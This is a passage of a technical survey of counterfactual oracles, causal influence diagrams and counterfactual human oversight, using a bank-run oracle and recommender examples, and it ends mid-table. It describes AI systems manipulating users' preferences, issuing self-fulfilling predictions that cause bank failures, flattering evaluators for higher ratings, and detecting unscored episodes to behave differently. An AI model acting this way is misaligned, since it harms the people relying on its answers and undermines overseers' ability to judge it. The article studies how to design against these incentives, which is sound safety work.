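| People read every answer, and every answer earns a score | 0.95 | 0.9 | "fail" |
| People read every answer, and a coin decides which ones earn a score | 0.95*p* | 0.9*p* | "fail" |
| A coin decides which answers to hide, and every answer earns a score | 0.95 − 0.85*p* | 0.9 | "fail" if *p* is below about 0.059 |
| A coin decides which answers to hide, and only hidden answers earn a score | 0.1*p* | 0.9*p* | "survive" |

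In the second design, the random draw makes scores rarer but leaves their ranking unchanged. The third design works only if people hide enough answers, and the threshold of 0.059 depends on how depositors react, so a designer who has never seen a run on this bank wouldn't know where to set it. The fourth design doesn't require this knowledge, because depositors' reactions never enter the score.

### An experiment with 26 companies

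Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scheme on a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies, numbered 1 to 26. If nobody sees the prediction, company *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*. If the public sees it, the 70%-plus-60% formula from the earlier profit example applies. The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and its only input is the company's identity. It learns only from erased episodes, since the others give it no feedback.

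Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted the network's mean squared error during training. It fell to zero in erased episodes but not in episodes where the public saw the prediction, because the network was predicting what would have happened if nobody had seen it.

The formula shows how large the second error should be once the network has learned the unread profits perfectly.

| Company | Prediction (equal to unread profit) | Profit after people read it | Error | Squared error |
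|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 56.25 |
| 20 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 3.24 |
| 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For company 1, the profit is 0.7 × 25 + 0.6 × 25 = 32.5, which is 30% above the prediction. If the questions cover all 26 companies equally often, the mean squared error in the read episodes should settle at about 19.1, and more training wouldn't reduce it.

The experiment confirms that a network can learn the counterfactual answers from erased episodes alone, but it is a weak test of safety. The network had to learn 26 fixed numbers, and none of its training targets depended on its output, so it had no opportunity to manipulate anything.

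An investor who wants to know what company 1 will earn gets a worse answer from the counterfactual oracle than from one that takes its audience into account. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle's answer becomes known. For these questions, the counterfactual oracle's answer is also the best one for its readers. The bank question is not of this kind, since the more accurate answer is "survive" if nobody reads it but "fail" if people do. The scheme is meant to give up some accuracy in that case.

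### One diagram for each kind of episode

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to explain why the scheme works. They draw a version of an ordinary oracle's diagram for each result of the coin flip.

In an unscored episode, called *read mode*, people read the answer, so the arrow from the answer to the world stays. The reward is always zero, so it has no incoming arrows. The oracle can affect the bank, but no path leads from the bank to the reward.

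In a scored episode, or *reward mode*, the causal diagram still has the arrows into the reward, but it has no arrow from the answer to the world because nobody reads the answer. The oracle therefore can't influence the bank's fate, even though the bank's fate affects the reward.

| | Unscored episode | Scored episode |
|---|---|---|
| Can the answer affect the bank's fate? | yes | no |
| Can the bank's fate affect the reward? | no | yes |
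| Value of control over the bank's fate | 0 | 0.1 |
| ICI on the bank's fate | no | no |

The value of control in a scored episode is the gap between the oracle's best score, 0.9, and a perfect 1. Everitt and colleagues wrote before anyone had defined the instrumental control incentive (ICI), so they described this as an incentive that the oracle cannot act on. In the later terminology, neither kind of episode has an ICI, because neither diagram has a directed path from the answer through the world to the reward.

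The remaining value of control shows where an arrow missing from the causal diagram would matter. If the oracle could influence the bank in a way the diagram omits, it would benefit from that influence in a scored episode but not in an unscored one.

### Both kinds of episode in one graph

Everitt and colleagues keep the two diagrams separate. A designer might instead want a single graph of the whole scheme, with the coin as a chance node. The analysis below is not in their paper, but it follows from the definition of an ICI in *Agent Incentives*.

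The combined graph must include every arrow that matters in at least one kind of episode. The answer has arrows to the bank's fate and to the reward, and the bank's fate has an arrow to the reward. The coin also has arrows to the bank's fate and to the reward, because it decides whether people read the answer and whether the answer is scored. The graph again contains a path from the answer through the bank's fate to the reward, so by the path criterion it admits an ICI on the bank's fate, even though neither separate diagram does.

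We can check whether the scheme has this incentive by applying the definition. The optimal answer is "survive", which earns 0.9*p*. Now suppose the oracle still answers "survive" but the bank behaves as if the answer were "fail".

- In a scored episode, the bank behaves exactly as before, because nobody reads the answer. The average score is still 0.9.
- In an unscored episode, the bank's chance of failure rises from 0.1 to 0.95, but the reward is zero whatever happens to the bank.

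The overall average is still 0.9*p*, so there is no ICI. This holds whatever the numbers are, because in any single episode either the answer can't change what happens to the bank, or what happens to the bank can't change the reward. Replacing one answer's effect on the bank with another's therefore never changes the reward.

The path criterion is correct about the combined graph, since it only shows that an ICI is possible. All four designs in the table of bank scores fit this graph, including those that reward the oracle for destroying the bank. The protection comes from the way the coin switches the arrows on and off, which an ordinary causal graph doesn't show.

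The designers build a mechanism that blocks the path in every episode, and they can inspect that mechanism. The scheme therefore doesn't rely on probabilities happening to cancel out, which is unlikely by Meek's theorem.

Everitt and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that graphical models are not ideal when the outcome of one node determines the structure of another part of the graph. For such cases they suggest decision trees and game trees, which are more flexible but less compact. A tree for the counterfactual oracle would have a branch for each result of the coin flip, and the answer would have different consequences on each branch. *Agent Incentives* repeats the warning about causal relationships that change.

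Statisticians have developed a more compact solution. *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2013) explains that an ordinary graph can encode only independences that hold in every context. *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (2013) calls an arrow "vacuous" in a given context if it has no effect there, and deletes it before checking which variables are independent. *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (2020) labels each arrow with the contexts in which it has no effect.

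These papers do not deal with incentives, but their notation suits the counterfactual oracle. The arrow from the answer to the bank's fate is labelled "absent when scored", and the arrows from the answer and the bank's fate to the reward are labelled "absent when unscored". Setting the coin to either result then gives the corresponding diagram by Everitt and colleagues. An analyst can check each context separately and rule out an ICI if no context contains a complete path. This shortcut works only if the answer can't influence the coin, since otherwise the oracle's choice could change which arrows are present.

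### If the oracle can see the coin

The procedure hides the result of the coin flip from the oracle. If the oracle did know before answering whether an episode is scored, "survive" would still be the best answer in scored episodes, but all answers would tie in unscored episodes because each earns zero.

An oracle that answers "survive" in every episode earns 0.9*p* on average, and so does one that answers "survive" in scored episodes and "fail" in all the others. Training rewards them equally, but when people read their answers, the bank fails with probability 0.1 under the first oracle and 0.95 under the second. The second oracle would also have a perfect record of honest answers in the episodes the scorer checks.

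There is still no ICI on the bank's fate, because the oracle gains nothing from causing a failure that doesn't affect its score. It also gains nothing from learning the result of the coin flip, since the best it can do is 0.9*p* either way. An analyst who tested only for these incentives would reach the same verdict whether or not the oracle can see the coin. But when every answer ties, nothing in the scoring makes the answers that people read useful or harmless. Those answers depend on habits left over from training, or on any slight preference the oracle has besides its score.

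An oracle that can't see the coin has to give one answer that serves for both kinds of episode, so rewards in unread episodes keep the read answers accurate. A designer should therefore check the arrows into the decision as well as the paths out of it. An arrow from the coin to the answer is an obvious problem, but the question can also reveal the coin's result. If the designers only score questions that resolve within a week, an oracle asked about the next decade can infer that its answer won't be rewarded. A system might recognise a test from other clues too. Tossing the coin after the question is asked, with the same *p* for every question, removes the clue in the question, but the scorer then has to be able to check every question that people ask.

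## Scoring against a modelled world in which nobody reads the answer

Whenever an answer is really erased, somebody goes without it, and the oracle gets no reward for the answers that people do read. A designer can avoid both problems by letting people read every answer and scoring it against a model of what would have happened if nobody had. The score then depends on how good the model is. Researchers have proposed versions of this method for oracles and for recommendation algorithms, but not all of them remove the same arrow from the causal diagram.

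### A second world in the diagram

In the frameworks paper, Everitt and colleagues draw the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a type of diagram that Balke and Pearl described in 1994. A twin network represents the actual world and an imagined one with the same background causes, so the bank has the same loans, reserves and nervous depositors in both. The worlds differ because people read the answer only in the actual one.

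The reward depends on the answer and on the state of the imagined world. Unlike the diagram of an ordinary oracle, this one has no arrow from the actual world to the reward, so the answer's effect on the actual bank doesn't change the reward. The imagined bank does affect the reward, but the answer can't influence that bank because nobody in the imagined world reads the answer. No directed path runs from the answer through either bank to the reward, so the path criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on either bank.

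In the bank example, the outcomes of the actual bank and the imagined one now depend on the same background number from 1 to 100. If the number is 40 and people read "fail", the actual bank fails and the imagined one survives, so the oracle's answer counts as wrong. Averaged over all the numbers, "fail" scores 0.1 and "survive" scores 0.9. The sampling probability *p* no longer enters the calculation because every episode earns a score.

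The scorer has to estimate what would have happened to the bank if nobody had read the answer. It can do this from facts that were already settled when the oracle answered, such as the bank's balance sheet. It could also wait and reason backwards from what happens to the actual bank. This uses more information but is risky, because the actual bank's fate depends on the answer. Suppose the scorer underestimates how strongly depositors react to the answer and assumes that any bank that failed would have failed anyway. "Fail" then scores 0.95, the same as under ordinary scoring. Using the actual outcome as evidence about the imagined one restores the arrow that the twin network left out, and only a correct model of how depositors react would cancel its effect.

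### An oracle that plans for a blank screen

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) puts the imagined world inside the system that chooses the answer. His designs use two diagrams. One shows the *learning world*, which is the real world, where the system observes events and trains a predictive model on them. The other shows the *planning world*, a deliberately altered copy in which the system works out its best action. The system then performs that action in the real world.

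This oracle can only display text on a screen. In its planning world, Holtman cuts the arrow from the answer to the next state of the world and substitutes the effect of displaying nothing, so people see a blank screen whatever text the oracle chooses. The reward measures how well that text describes the planning world two time steps later. The oracle therefore selects the best description of a future in which the screen stayed blank. This suits people who ask about risks, because they want what Holtman calls self-negating prophecies, predictions they hope to prevent from coming true.

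The model must accurately predict what happens when the screen is blank, but the real oracle always displays something, so its records contain no such cases to learn from. Actually erasing some answers would supply the missing data. Holtman interprets these erasures as a kind of exploration, in which a learning system tries an action to find out its effects.

He also suggests using records from times when people had asked about something else. If the oracle answered a question about wheat prices on Tuesday, depositors learned nothing about the bank from its answer, so Tuesday's events are evidence of what happens without a prediction about the bank. This works only if the other answers are uninformative about the bank. A warning about one bank may frighten the customers of another, so an oracle that specialises in banks might have few usable records.

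### Clicks predicted from original opinions

Carey and colleagues redesigned a recommendation algorithm so that it is rewarded for the clicks a model predicts from a user's original opinions. This removes the arrow from the user's changed opinions to the reward in the causal diagram. *Agent Incentives* adds that the algorithm still has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the predicted clicks, which is desirable because it gives the algorithm a reason to find posts that people want to read.

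Here the click model must accurately predict the clicks of a user whose opinions the posts have not changed. In his thesis, Carey redraws the design as a twin network to make this explicit. In the imagined world, the user sees "inert" posts that do not change their opinions, and the reward is the number of "hypothetical clicks" that a user with those opinions would give to the posts the algorithm actually chose. Nobody can observe this number, because real users click according to their actual opinions. Carey cites Carroll and colleagues (2022), who inferred hidden preferences from gradual shifts in behaviour over long sequences of interactions, but their method needs assumptions about how preferences change.

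Both training methods that Carey and colleagues suggested have drawbacks. Training only on users who each saw one post would discard nearly all the data a platform collects. Assuming that posts are independent is convenient, but the assumption is false whenever one post changes how people react to the next.

The bank example shows how contaminated data can undo such a design. Suppose a scorer estimates the failure rate from old records, and people had read "fail" in a fraction *m* of them. Its estimate is 0.1 + 0.85*m*. Once *m* exceeds about 0.47, the estimate is above one half, so "fail" scores higher than "survive" and the oracle starts a run. The oracle has no ICI on the bank's fate, since today's answer can't alter old records. If the developers later retrain the scorer on new records, that protection weakens, because today's answer can then affect how the scorer rates later answers.

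### Holding a delicate variable still

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe the general form these designs share in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They start with what they call *delicate* state, a part of the world that is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers can't easily write a reward for it, and manipulable if an agent that aims to influence it can easily do harm.

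A variable can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no acceptable ranking of its values, as with people's political views. The law may forbid steering it, as with the market price of an asset. Or the variable may be the mechanism that computes the reward, so an agent that tampers with it can also disable the penalty for tampering. Even if the reward function leaves the variable out, the agent may still benefit from changing it as a means to something else.

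Farquhar and colleagues therefore change what the agent maximises. They choose a default action, written ā, and work out how the delicate state Z would have developed after it. They then evaluate every possible action *a* as though Z had developed in that way. Up to a constant, the *path-specific objective* is the expected value of

$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

U is the total reward, and π is the policy the analyst assumes for later actions. The subscripts mean that the agent takes action *a* while Z has the value it would have had under ā. The definition of an ICI uses the same kind of nested counterfactual to test for an incentive. Here the agent maximises it, so the agent gains nothing by influencing Z.

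Farquhar and colleagues delete the arrows into the delicate state Z from the agent's action and from the rest of the state that the action affects. By the path criterion, the agent then has no ICI on Z. An agent trained on this objective is optimal for the edited graph, even though it acts in a world where the effects represented by the deleted arrows still exist, so Farquhar and colleagues argue that the edited graph is the right one for predicting its incentives.

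The result holds whichever default the designer picks, but the agent's safety may depend on that choice. Here are three possible defaults for the bank oracle, with the bank's fate as the delicate state.

| What the scorer assumes people read | Modelled chance of failure | Score of "fail" | Score of "survive" | Best answer | Actual chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | "survive" | 0.1 |
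| "survive" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | "survive" | 0.1 |
| "fail" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | "fail" | 0.95 |

The oracle has no ICI on the bank's fate in any row. In the last row it brings down the bank anyway, because the designer chose a default in which the bank was already likely to collapse.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. The most principled is to simulate how the delicate state would develop under a policy that the designer trusts. If that is too hard, the designer can write a rule for how the state tends to change on its own. The crudest option is to freeze the state at its present value, which works if it would not have changed much. Farquhar and colleagues classify the recommender with a frozen model of a user's preferences as an example of this. With any of these methods, the substituted value must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action, or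 the ICI returns.

In a small invented world, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but the agent must first push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent whose objective treats the person's position as the delicate state evaluates its plans as though pushing had no effect, so it takes the long path and earns 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short path, because it ignores only changes it would cause and can still respond to changes that have already happened.

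### When no experiment can measure the objective

For the bank oracle, a real experiment can measure the path-specific objective. Scoring requires only the rate at which the bank fails when nobody reads the answer, and erased episodes show this rate directly. With several time steps, an experiment usually can't measure the quantity needed for scoring.

The difficulty comes from variables that affect the reward in two ways, one of which the designer wants to keep and the other to cut. On a news site, for example, good recommendations make a user visit more often. More visits lead to more clicks, which the designer is happy to reward, but they also give the site more chances to change the user's preferences, an effect the designer wants to ignore. The objective is therefore how often a user would click if she visited as often as today's recommendations lead her to, but had the preferences she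 would have developed by visiting as often as under the default. No real user is in both situations. Randomizing the recommendations across a million users wouldn't help, because each user would still have only one visiting history.

Farquhar and colleagues take from Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) the general result on which path-specific effects an experiment can identify. When an experiment cannot identify the effect, a simulator can still compute it by running both histories with the same random background and combining them. Outside a simulator, an analyst needs extra assumptions about how the two histories relate, though in some cases milder assumptions are enough to bound the effect. The estimate may be inaccurate, but there is no ICI as long as the substituted state does not depend on the action.

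### An experiment with simulated readers

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated content recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built to study how learning systems change their users. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, it samples users, favouring more loyal types, and a small neural network chooses an article type for each. The network receives a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal, and all users become slightly more interested in whatever they were shown.

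The networks learn by gradient descent over 2,000 steps. Every 10 steps, a second process compares their scores and replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, reasoning that a service may try to win loyal customers by being good. They changed only the score used to choose which networks to copy, computing it as though preferences had followed a default course.

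The experiments used all three kinds of default. One froze preferences at their starting values. Another simulated the preferences users would have developed if given random articles. The third assumed that each user's favourite type became slightly more attractive at every step. Each condition ran with 100 random seeds.

All three versions reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, and the simulated random policy did slightly better than the other two. The networks predicted clicks about as accurately as before. Loyalty changed at about the same rate, as intended, and training took less than 15% longer.

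Preferences still drifted. Some drift occurred even with completely random recommendations, because people in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender speeds this up even without an incentive to, since it keeps showing users the topics they already prefer. The experiment also gave the method an important advantage, because its designers had written the rule by which preferences change and could compute the counterfactual preferences exactly. A real platform would have to estimate that rule from the behaviour of users it has already influenced.

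### When another variable gives the same information

In 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised an objection that applies to any design that protects some effects of an action and rewards others. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players and makes money by selling weapons. The game can sell an expensive weapon by matching a newcomer against a stronger player who is using it. The newcomer loses, blames the defeat on the weapon, and buys one.

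To discourage this, the designers reward the algorithm for the purchases that a model predicts the newcomer would make with their original opinion of the weapons and everything else as it is after the match. Suppose the algorithm can choose an opponent with a plain longsword or one with a flashy but equally good sword that costs more. The newcomer learns the same lesson about swords from either match, so with the original opinion restored, the model predicts that they will buy the cheaper one in both cases. The algorithm therefore gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

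Suppose the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword. The mace is as effective as the longsword, but players use it differently. A newcomer who loses to a mace comes away overrating maces and also knowing something about how to fight with one. The designers protect the newcomer's opinion of maces but not their knowledge of how to use them.

| Opponent's weapon | Newcomer's knowledge | Newcomer's opinion | Purchase | Does it occur in the data? |
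|---|---|---|---|---|
| longsword | swords | original | longsword | yes |
| mace | maces | overrates maces | mace | yes |
| mace | maces | original | ? | no |

The reward depends on the last row, which describes a case that never happens. A model that predicts purchases from opinions and one that predicts them from knowledge both fit all the data equally well. The first predicts that the newcomer in the last row will buy a longsword, so the algorithm gains nothing by matching them with the mace. The second predicts that they will buy the mace, so the algorithm keeps manipulating newcomers.

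More data may not solve the problem either. A few players might see the mace in action and keep their original opinion, but they are likely to be unusual. An artist, for example, might ignore how powerful weapons are and buy the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then choose every newcomer's opponent based on how that artist behaves.

The same thing can happen to a bank oracle. Suppose its scorer holds withdrawals at the level they would have reached if nobody had read the answer, but also uses the week's actual newspaper coverage. After people read "fail", withdrawals and alarming headlines both rise. A model that has learned to predict failure from headlines will still give "fail" a high score. The twin network and Holtman's oracle avoid this by modelling the whole world as it would be if the answer were unread, so that only the answer itself enters the score from the actual world.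 A recommender can't be scored this way, since its designers want some of its reward to come from its effects on users.

The researchers who had defined the incentive agreed that an agent may still influence a variable without one, especially if the variable is statistically related to the reward. They held that the concept serves its intended purpose of identifying what an agent would use as a means to its reward. They had added "instrumental" to the term "control incentive" to distinguish it from influence that is merely a side effect. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than this suggested, since the agent can learn to behave just as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected variable.

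Armstrong's reply is hard to dismiss because the line between instrument and side effect can depend on how the analyst draws the agent. Carey gives the example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, of a *Q-learner*, a program that learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each action and then chooses the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst draws the whole program as an agent pursuing reward, it has an ICI on the future states that lead to reward. If the analyst draws only the part that selects the highest estimate as the agent, its effect on those states becomes a side effect. The program is the same either way, and Carey points out that any harmful influence may be just as finely tuned to its objective.

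Holtman answered the objection by redrawing the diagram. He added an arrow linking what newcomers know and what they think of the weapons. He also restored a direct arrow from the match to the purchase, since the other two variables can't account for every effect of a match. For instance, an opponent might win and steal all of a newcomer's possessions, which the newcomer would then have to replace. Because the diagram now shows knowledge as a separate route, the designers can protect it in the same way as opinion.

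This deals with the mace, but it has a drawback that Holtman acknowledged. Each additional variable the designers protect makes the algorithm worse at increasing purchases. If they protect every variable, they might as well pick opponents at random. They have to decide for themselves which effects of a match are legitimate ways to earn money, because that can't be read from a diagram.

He also gave an example in which the protection works. A site suggests five posts in turn, and a user who ignores one leaves. A user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on a first panda post with probability 0.4. Reading a panda post makes the user so fond of pandas that they are certain to click on any later panda posts.

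| Five suggestions | Average clicks | Average clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| all cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| all pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An algorithm that maximises real clicks suggests panda posts, because changing the user's tastes more than doubles its reward. An algorithm rewarded for predicted clicks suggests cat posts and gives up about half of the clicks it could have had. The click model here accurately predicts how each kind of user responds to each kind of post, which the data from the weapons game could not establish. But if the site offered only panda posts, its readers would still end up devoted to pandas.

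### Harm without an incentive

Removing a system's incentive to influence a variable makes the system safe only if its remaining influence on that variable is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call such a variable *stable*. They compare a variable that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but stays shut if people fumble with it or use it as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since many influences already pull people in different directions.

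One harmful example is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but the researchers know of no general way to prove that one is stable. They regard stability as an empirical question and a matter of degree. Preferences in their simulation were unstable because they drifted under random recommendations. Real preferences could be unstable in a more worrying way if the posts that a user finds most interesting today also happen to radicalise them.

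An oracle with no ICI on a bank's fate can still make the bank more likely to fail. Suppose a weaker bank fails with probability 0.6 if people read "survive" or read nothing, and with probability 0.95 if they read "fail". If the oracle is scored against the unread world, "fail" is the better answer, because it is correct there with probability 0.6, compared with 0.4 for "survive". The oracle answers honestly, and its answer raises the chance of failure from 0.6 to 0.95. Real erasures would have the same result, because they reward the same answer.

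Carey defines an *impact incentive* to cover such cases. The analyst chooses a baseline policy π′, a way δ of measuring the distance between two values of a variable W, and a threshold *c*. There is an impact incentive on W if, for every optimal policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(W^{\pi},\,W^{\pi'})\big] > c$$

where W^π is the value of W when the agent follows π. The definition asks only how far optimal behaviour moves the variable. For the weaker bank, let the baseline be an oracle that always answers "survive", and let the distance be 1 if the bank's fate differs and 0 if it is the same. If the background number again runs from 1 to 100, the bank fails up to 60 under the baseline and up to 95 under the optimal answer. The average distance is 0.35, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below that. For the original bank, the optimal answer is also "survive", the distance is zero,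 and there is no impact incentive.

Carey's graphical test is correspondingly broader than the one for an ICI. A diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable if the decision has a directed path to the variable and a directed path to the utility, whether or not the variable lies on the path to the utility. Every scheme in which people read a scored answer and react to it admits such an incentive, so the test is mainly useful for listing the variables whose stability the designer has to check.

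A designer who finds an unstable variable could penalise the agent for moving it away from a baseline. Carey points out that such an *impact measure* gives the agent an ICI on the variable, since the agent has a reason to hold it in place. He recommends impact measures when designers know how the variable ought to behave and want the agent to defend it, for example against extremists who post propaganda on a platform. If designers are worried about manipulation by the agent but accept other changes to the variable, he prefers a path-specific objective.

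An impact measure works badly for the bank oracle. Suppose the penalty is λ times the average distance. For the weaker bank, the answer "fail" then scores 0.6 − 0.35λ and "survive" scores 0.4. When λ is greater than about 0.57, the oracle scores highest by telling depositors that the bank will survive when it will probably fail.

### Choosing between real and modelled erasures

With real erasures, the world in which nobody reads the answer actually occurs, so nobody needs to model how depositors would behave in it. The coin also avoids Armstrong and Gorman's problem because it is independent of everything else in the episode, which makes the unread cases a fair sample of all cases rather than an unusual subset.

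A modelled score is better when hiding the output would be unacceptable or would defeat the purpose. A hospital may be unwilling to withhold predictions from a random sample of its patients. A recommender can't learn which posts people would click on by hiding the posts from them. A model can also score every answer, which matters if there are few questions and *p* would have to be small. But the designer must draw the causal graph correctly, decide which variables to protect, and measure them well enough to model them. Farquhar and colleagues describe this last step as hard for psychological states such as beliefs.

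Errors in the model are less dangerous for an oracle than for a recommender. A bank oracle's model predicts what happens when nobody reads the answer, so it doesn't take the answer as an input, and the oracle can't search for an answer that exploits a flaw in the model. The recommender's click model has to take the posts as an input, so an algorithm that tries many posts will tend to find the ones whose appeal the model overestimates.

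The two methods can also be combined, as Holtman's view of erasures as exploration implies. For banks like the original one, 100 erased episodes would estimate the unread failure rate of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.03, which is easily precise enough for the scorer to identify "survive" as the better answer. People could then read every later answer. But depositors and banks change, and a designer who stops erasing answers loses the only direct way to detect that the model is out of date. Continuing to erase one answer in a hundred, and comparing the modelled outcomes with the real ones, would keep that check.

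## When a person judges a random sample of actions

Real and modelled erasures both rely on a fact that an automatic scorer can look up or estimate, such as whether a bank survived the week. A person has to judge whether a letter to worried depositors was fair, or whether a plan to rescue the bank was wise, because no such fact settles these questions. People are slow and expensive, so Christiano's counterfactual oversight randomly selects which actions they judge.

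### How counterfactual oversight works

Developers usually label some data, train a system on it and then put the system to use. Arbital's page on oversight and training data describes two well-known weaknesses of this approach. The data goes out of date as the world changes, and it may contain coincidences that don't hold elsewhere. For instance, an oracle trained on data from a decade when only small banks failed may learn to rate every large bank as safe. Christiano's remedy for both is to keep training the system on cases it encounters in use.

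1. A case arrives, and the system acts on it.
2. A random draw selects the case for judgement with probability *p*. The system cannot predict the result.
3. If the draw selects the case, a person judges it, and the developers train the system on that judgement.
4. Otherwise, nobody judges the case.

Any case might therefore become a training case. The judgement can come long after the action, and a group can replace the single evaluator. The companion Arbital page gives two reasons for keeping *p* above zero: people who judge cases very rarely forget their task, and the system needs examples of their judgements. Christiano expects capable systems to need few examples, because they can also infer people's judgements from what they say. For example, someone who says "Please be careful with those boxes" would probably disapprove of a plan to drop them.

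Christiano thought the full scheme was more than most applications need. He valued it as a solution that needed relatively few resources and would work even in extreme cases. Before he thought of it, he had expected that human training could only give sophisticated AI systems extra information, and could not help define correct behaviour for them.

### One procedure under two names

If erasing an answer amounts to selecting an episode for training, counterfactual oversight and the counterfactual oracle are the same procedure. Wei Dai lists its four essential features:

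- A program computes the score by measuring the distance between the output and the label.
- The output has no influence on the label.
- Training never stops, so the system can adjust when conditions change.
- A random draw selects the training episodes.

On this view, counterfactual oversight is a counterfactual oracle that imitates a person. The question put to the oracle is what the person would say about a case, and the label is the person's answer when consulted.

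Random sampling matches the erased-answer setup exactly if the system's output has no influence on the person's answer. The derivation for erased answers then applies unchanged, and the system does best by predicting what the person would say if the case were sampled. Everitt and colleagues draw the same causal structure for ordinary supervised learning, with no arrow from the system's answer to the label, and add that Christiano's "act-based agents" share this structure.

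In practice, Armstrong and O'Rourke hide a selected answer from everyone, whereas Christiano's system can act before the person gives any feedback. If the person answers late, the action's consequences can affect the label. Suppose the system warns a bank's depositors, the bank collapses, and an examiner reads about the collapse before saying what the warning should have been. The examiner's answer then depends on what the system did. To keep the match exact, the examiner has to work from a record that closed before the system acted.

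The match fails if the person rates the system's own action, because the rating then depends on that action. Christiano's two pages differ on whether the person does this. In one, the person tells the system what to do, which fits Wei Dai's account. In the other, the system tries to do what the evaluator "would rate highly", which suggests that the evaluator sees the action before rating it.

### What the evaluator sees, and when

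Suppose the bank oracle adds a paragraph of reasons to each answer, and the designers can have an examiner judge a random sample of cases. They could arrange the scoring in four ways.

| How a selected case earns its score | Path through the examiner's judgement? | Path through the bank's fate? |
|---|---|---|
| A program compares a hidden answer with events | no | no |
| The examiner answers without seeing the oracle's output, and a program compares the two answers | no | no, if the examiner uses only earlier records |
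| The examiner reads and rates the output before its results | yes | no |
| The examiner rates the output after seeing its results | yes | yes |

Each path in the table starts at the oracle's output and ends at the reward. When the answer is hidden and the program is automatic, the oracle has no judgement to influence, and its answer cannot reach the bank.

When the examiner answers independently, arrows run from the bank's records to the examiner's answer and from there to the reward. The oracle's output has its own arrow to the reward but none to the examiner's answer, so the oracle can't increase its reward by persuading her. However, it learns to reproduce her mistakes. If she would wrongly expect a sound bank to fail, the oracle scores best by answering "fail". The examiner must also be able to do the task herself. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023),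 a summary of Christiano's grant project, lists two problems to solve, which are overseeing domains "too complex for them to reason about unaided" and preventing harm when a system predicts its operator wrongly.

An examiner who rates the output before it takes effect can judge work that she couldn't have produced. She can also give a warning a low rating because she expects it to cause a bank run. But the output affects her judgement, which determines the reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on her judgement. It admits no ICI on whether the bank fails, because she gives her rating before that is settled.

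Waiting for the results gives the examiner better information, but it also opens the remaining causal path, in which the oracle's warning affects the results and the results affect her judgment. If she rewards only accuracy, the oracle again does best by causing a run. She might realise that the warning caused the bank to fail and give it a lower score, but the bank's safety then depends on her noticing.

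### Why sampling alone removes no incentive

Suppose the examiner rates outputs before their results are known, and honest reasons earn an average approval of 0.7 while flattering ones earn 0.8. If she judges a random sample, where each output is chosen with probability *p* and unjudged outputs score zero, the averages become 0.7*p* and 0.8*p*. Flattering reasons still score higher, whether she judges every output or one in a million.

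In general, if J is her judgement of an action *a*, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a] = p\,\mathbb{E}[J \mid a]$$

The formula resembles the one for erased answers, but there the oracle's output could not affect the fact the scorer checked it against, whereas here J depends on *a*. The incentive remains under the definition of an ICI because, for every positive *p*, the oracle's average reward falls from 0.8*p* to 0.7*p* if it flatters but the examiner judges as though it had been honest.

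Judging actions rarely can weaken an incentive if the action carries a penalty whether or not it is judged. Suppose a program deducts 0.002 for each flattering sentence, and one such sentence is enough to win the examiner over. At *p* = 0.01, flattery gains only 0.001 on average, which is less than the deduction. But this requires a program that recognises flattery, and designers who had one could use it without sampling.

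To remove the incentive by changing the diagram, the designers have to stop the scored output from influencing the evaluator's judgement. They can hide the output from the evaluator or have the evaluator answer independently.

### What sampling does provide

Sampling gives the evaluator more time for each case. Suppose examiners have 100 hours for 100,000 answers. Reading them all would leave 3.6 seconds for each. With a sampling probability of *p* = 0.001, they judge about 100 answers and can spend about an hour on each.

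The extra time can change which answer scores best. Suppose an examiner gives flattery zero if she recognises it, which happens with probability *s*. Flattery then earns 0.8(1 − *s*) on average, which is less than 0.7 once *s* exceeds 0.125. An hour's work may raise *s* above that threshold when a glance would not. However, the answer can still affect the score through her judgement, and a more skilful flatterer could lower *s* again.

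A random sample also makes the judged cases resemble the rest. If examiners looked only at large banks, the oracle could do worse on small ones without losing any reward. If it can't predict which cases will be drawn, it can't treat the judged cases differently from the others. Arbital presents this as a formal guarantee that a system that behaves well on its training cases will also behave well on the rest.

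The guarantee depends on the quality of the judgements. If examiners approve of flattery in the sampled answers, the oracle will flatter everyone else too. Rare faults also take longer to find when the sample is small. If *p* = 0.001 and one answer in 10,000 is faulty, an examiner sees a faulty answer about once in every ten million answers the oracle gives.

### Effects on later judgements

An examiner who judges many answers may remember them. Suppose an ingratiating answer on Monday earns 0.65, compared with 0.7 for an honest one, but makes her rate Tuesday's answer 0.85 instead of 0.7.

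| Monday's answer | Monday's approval | Tuesday's approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
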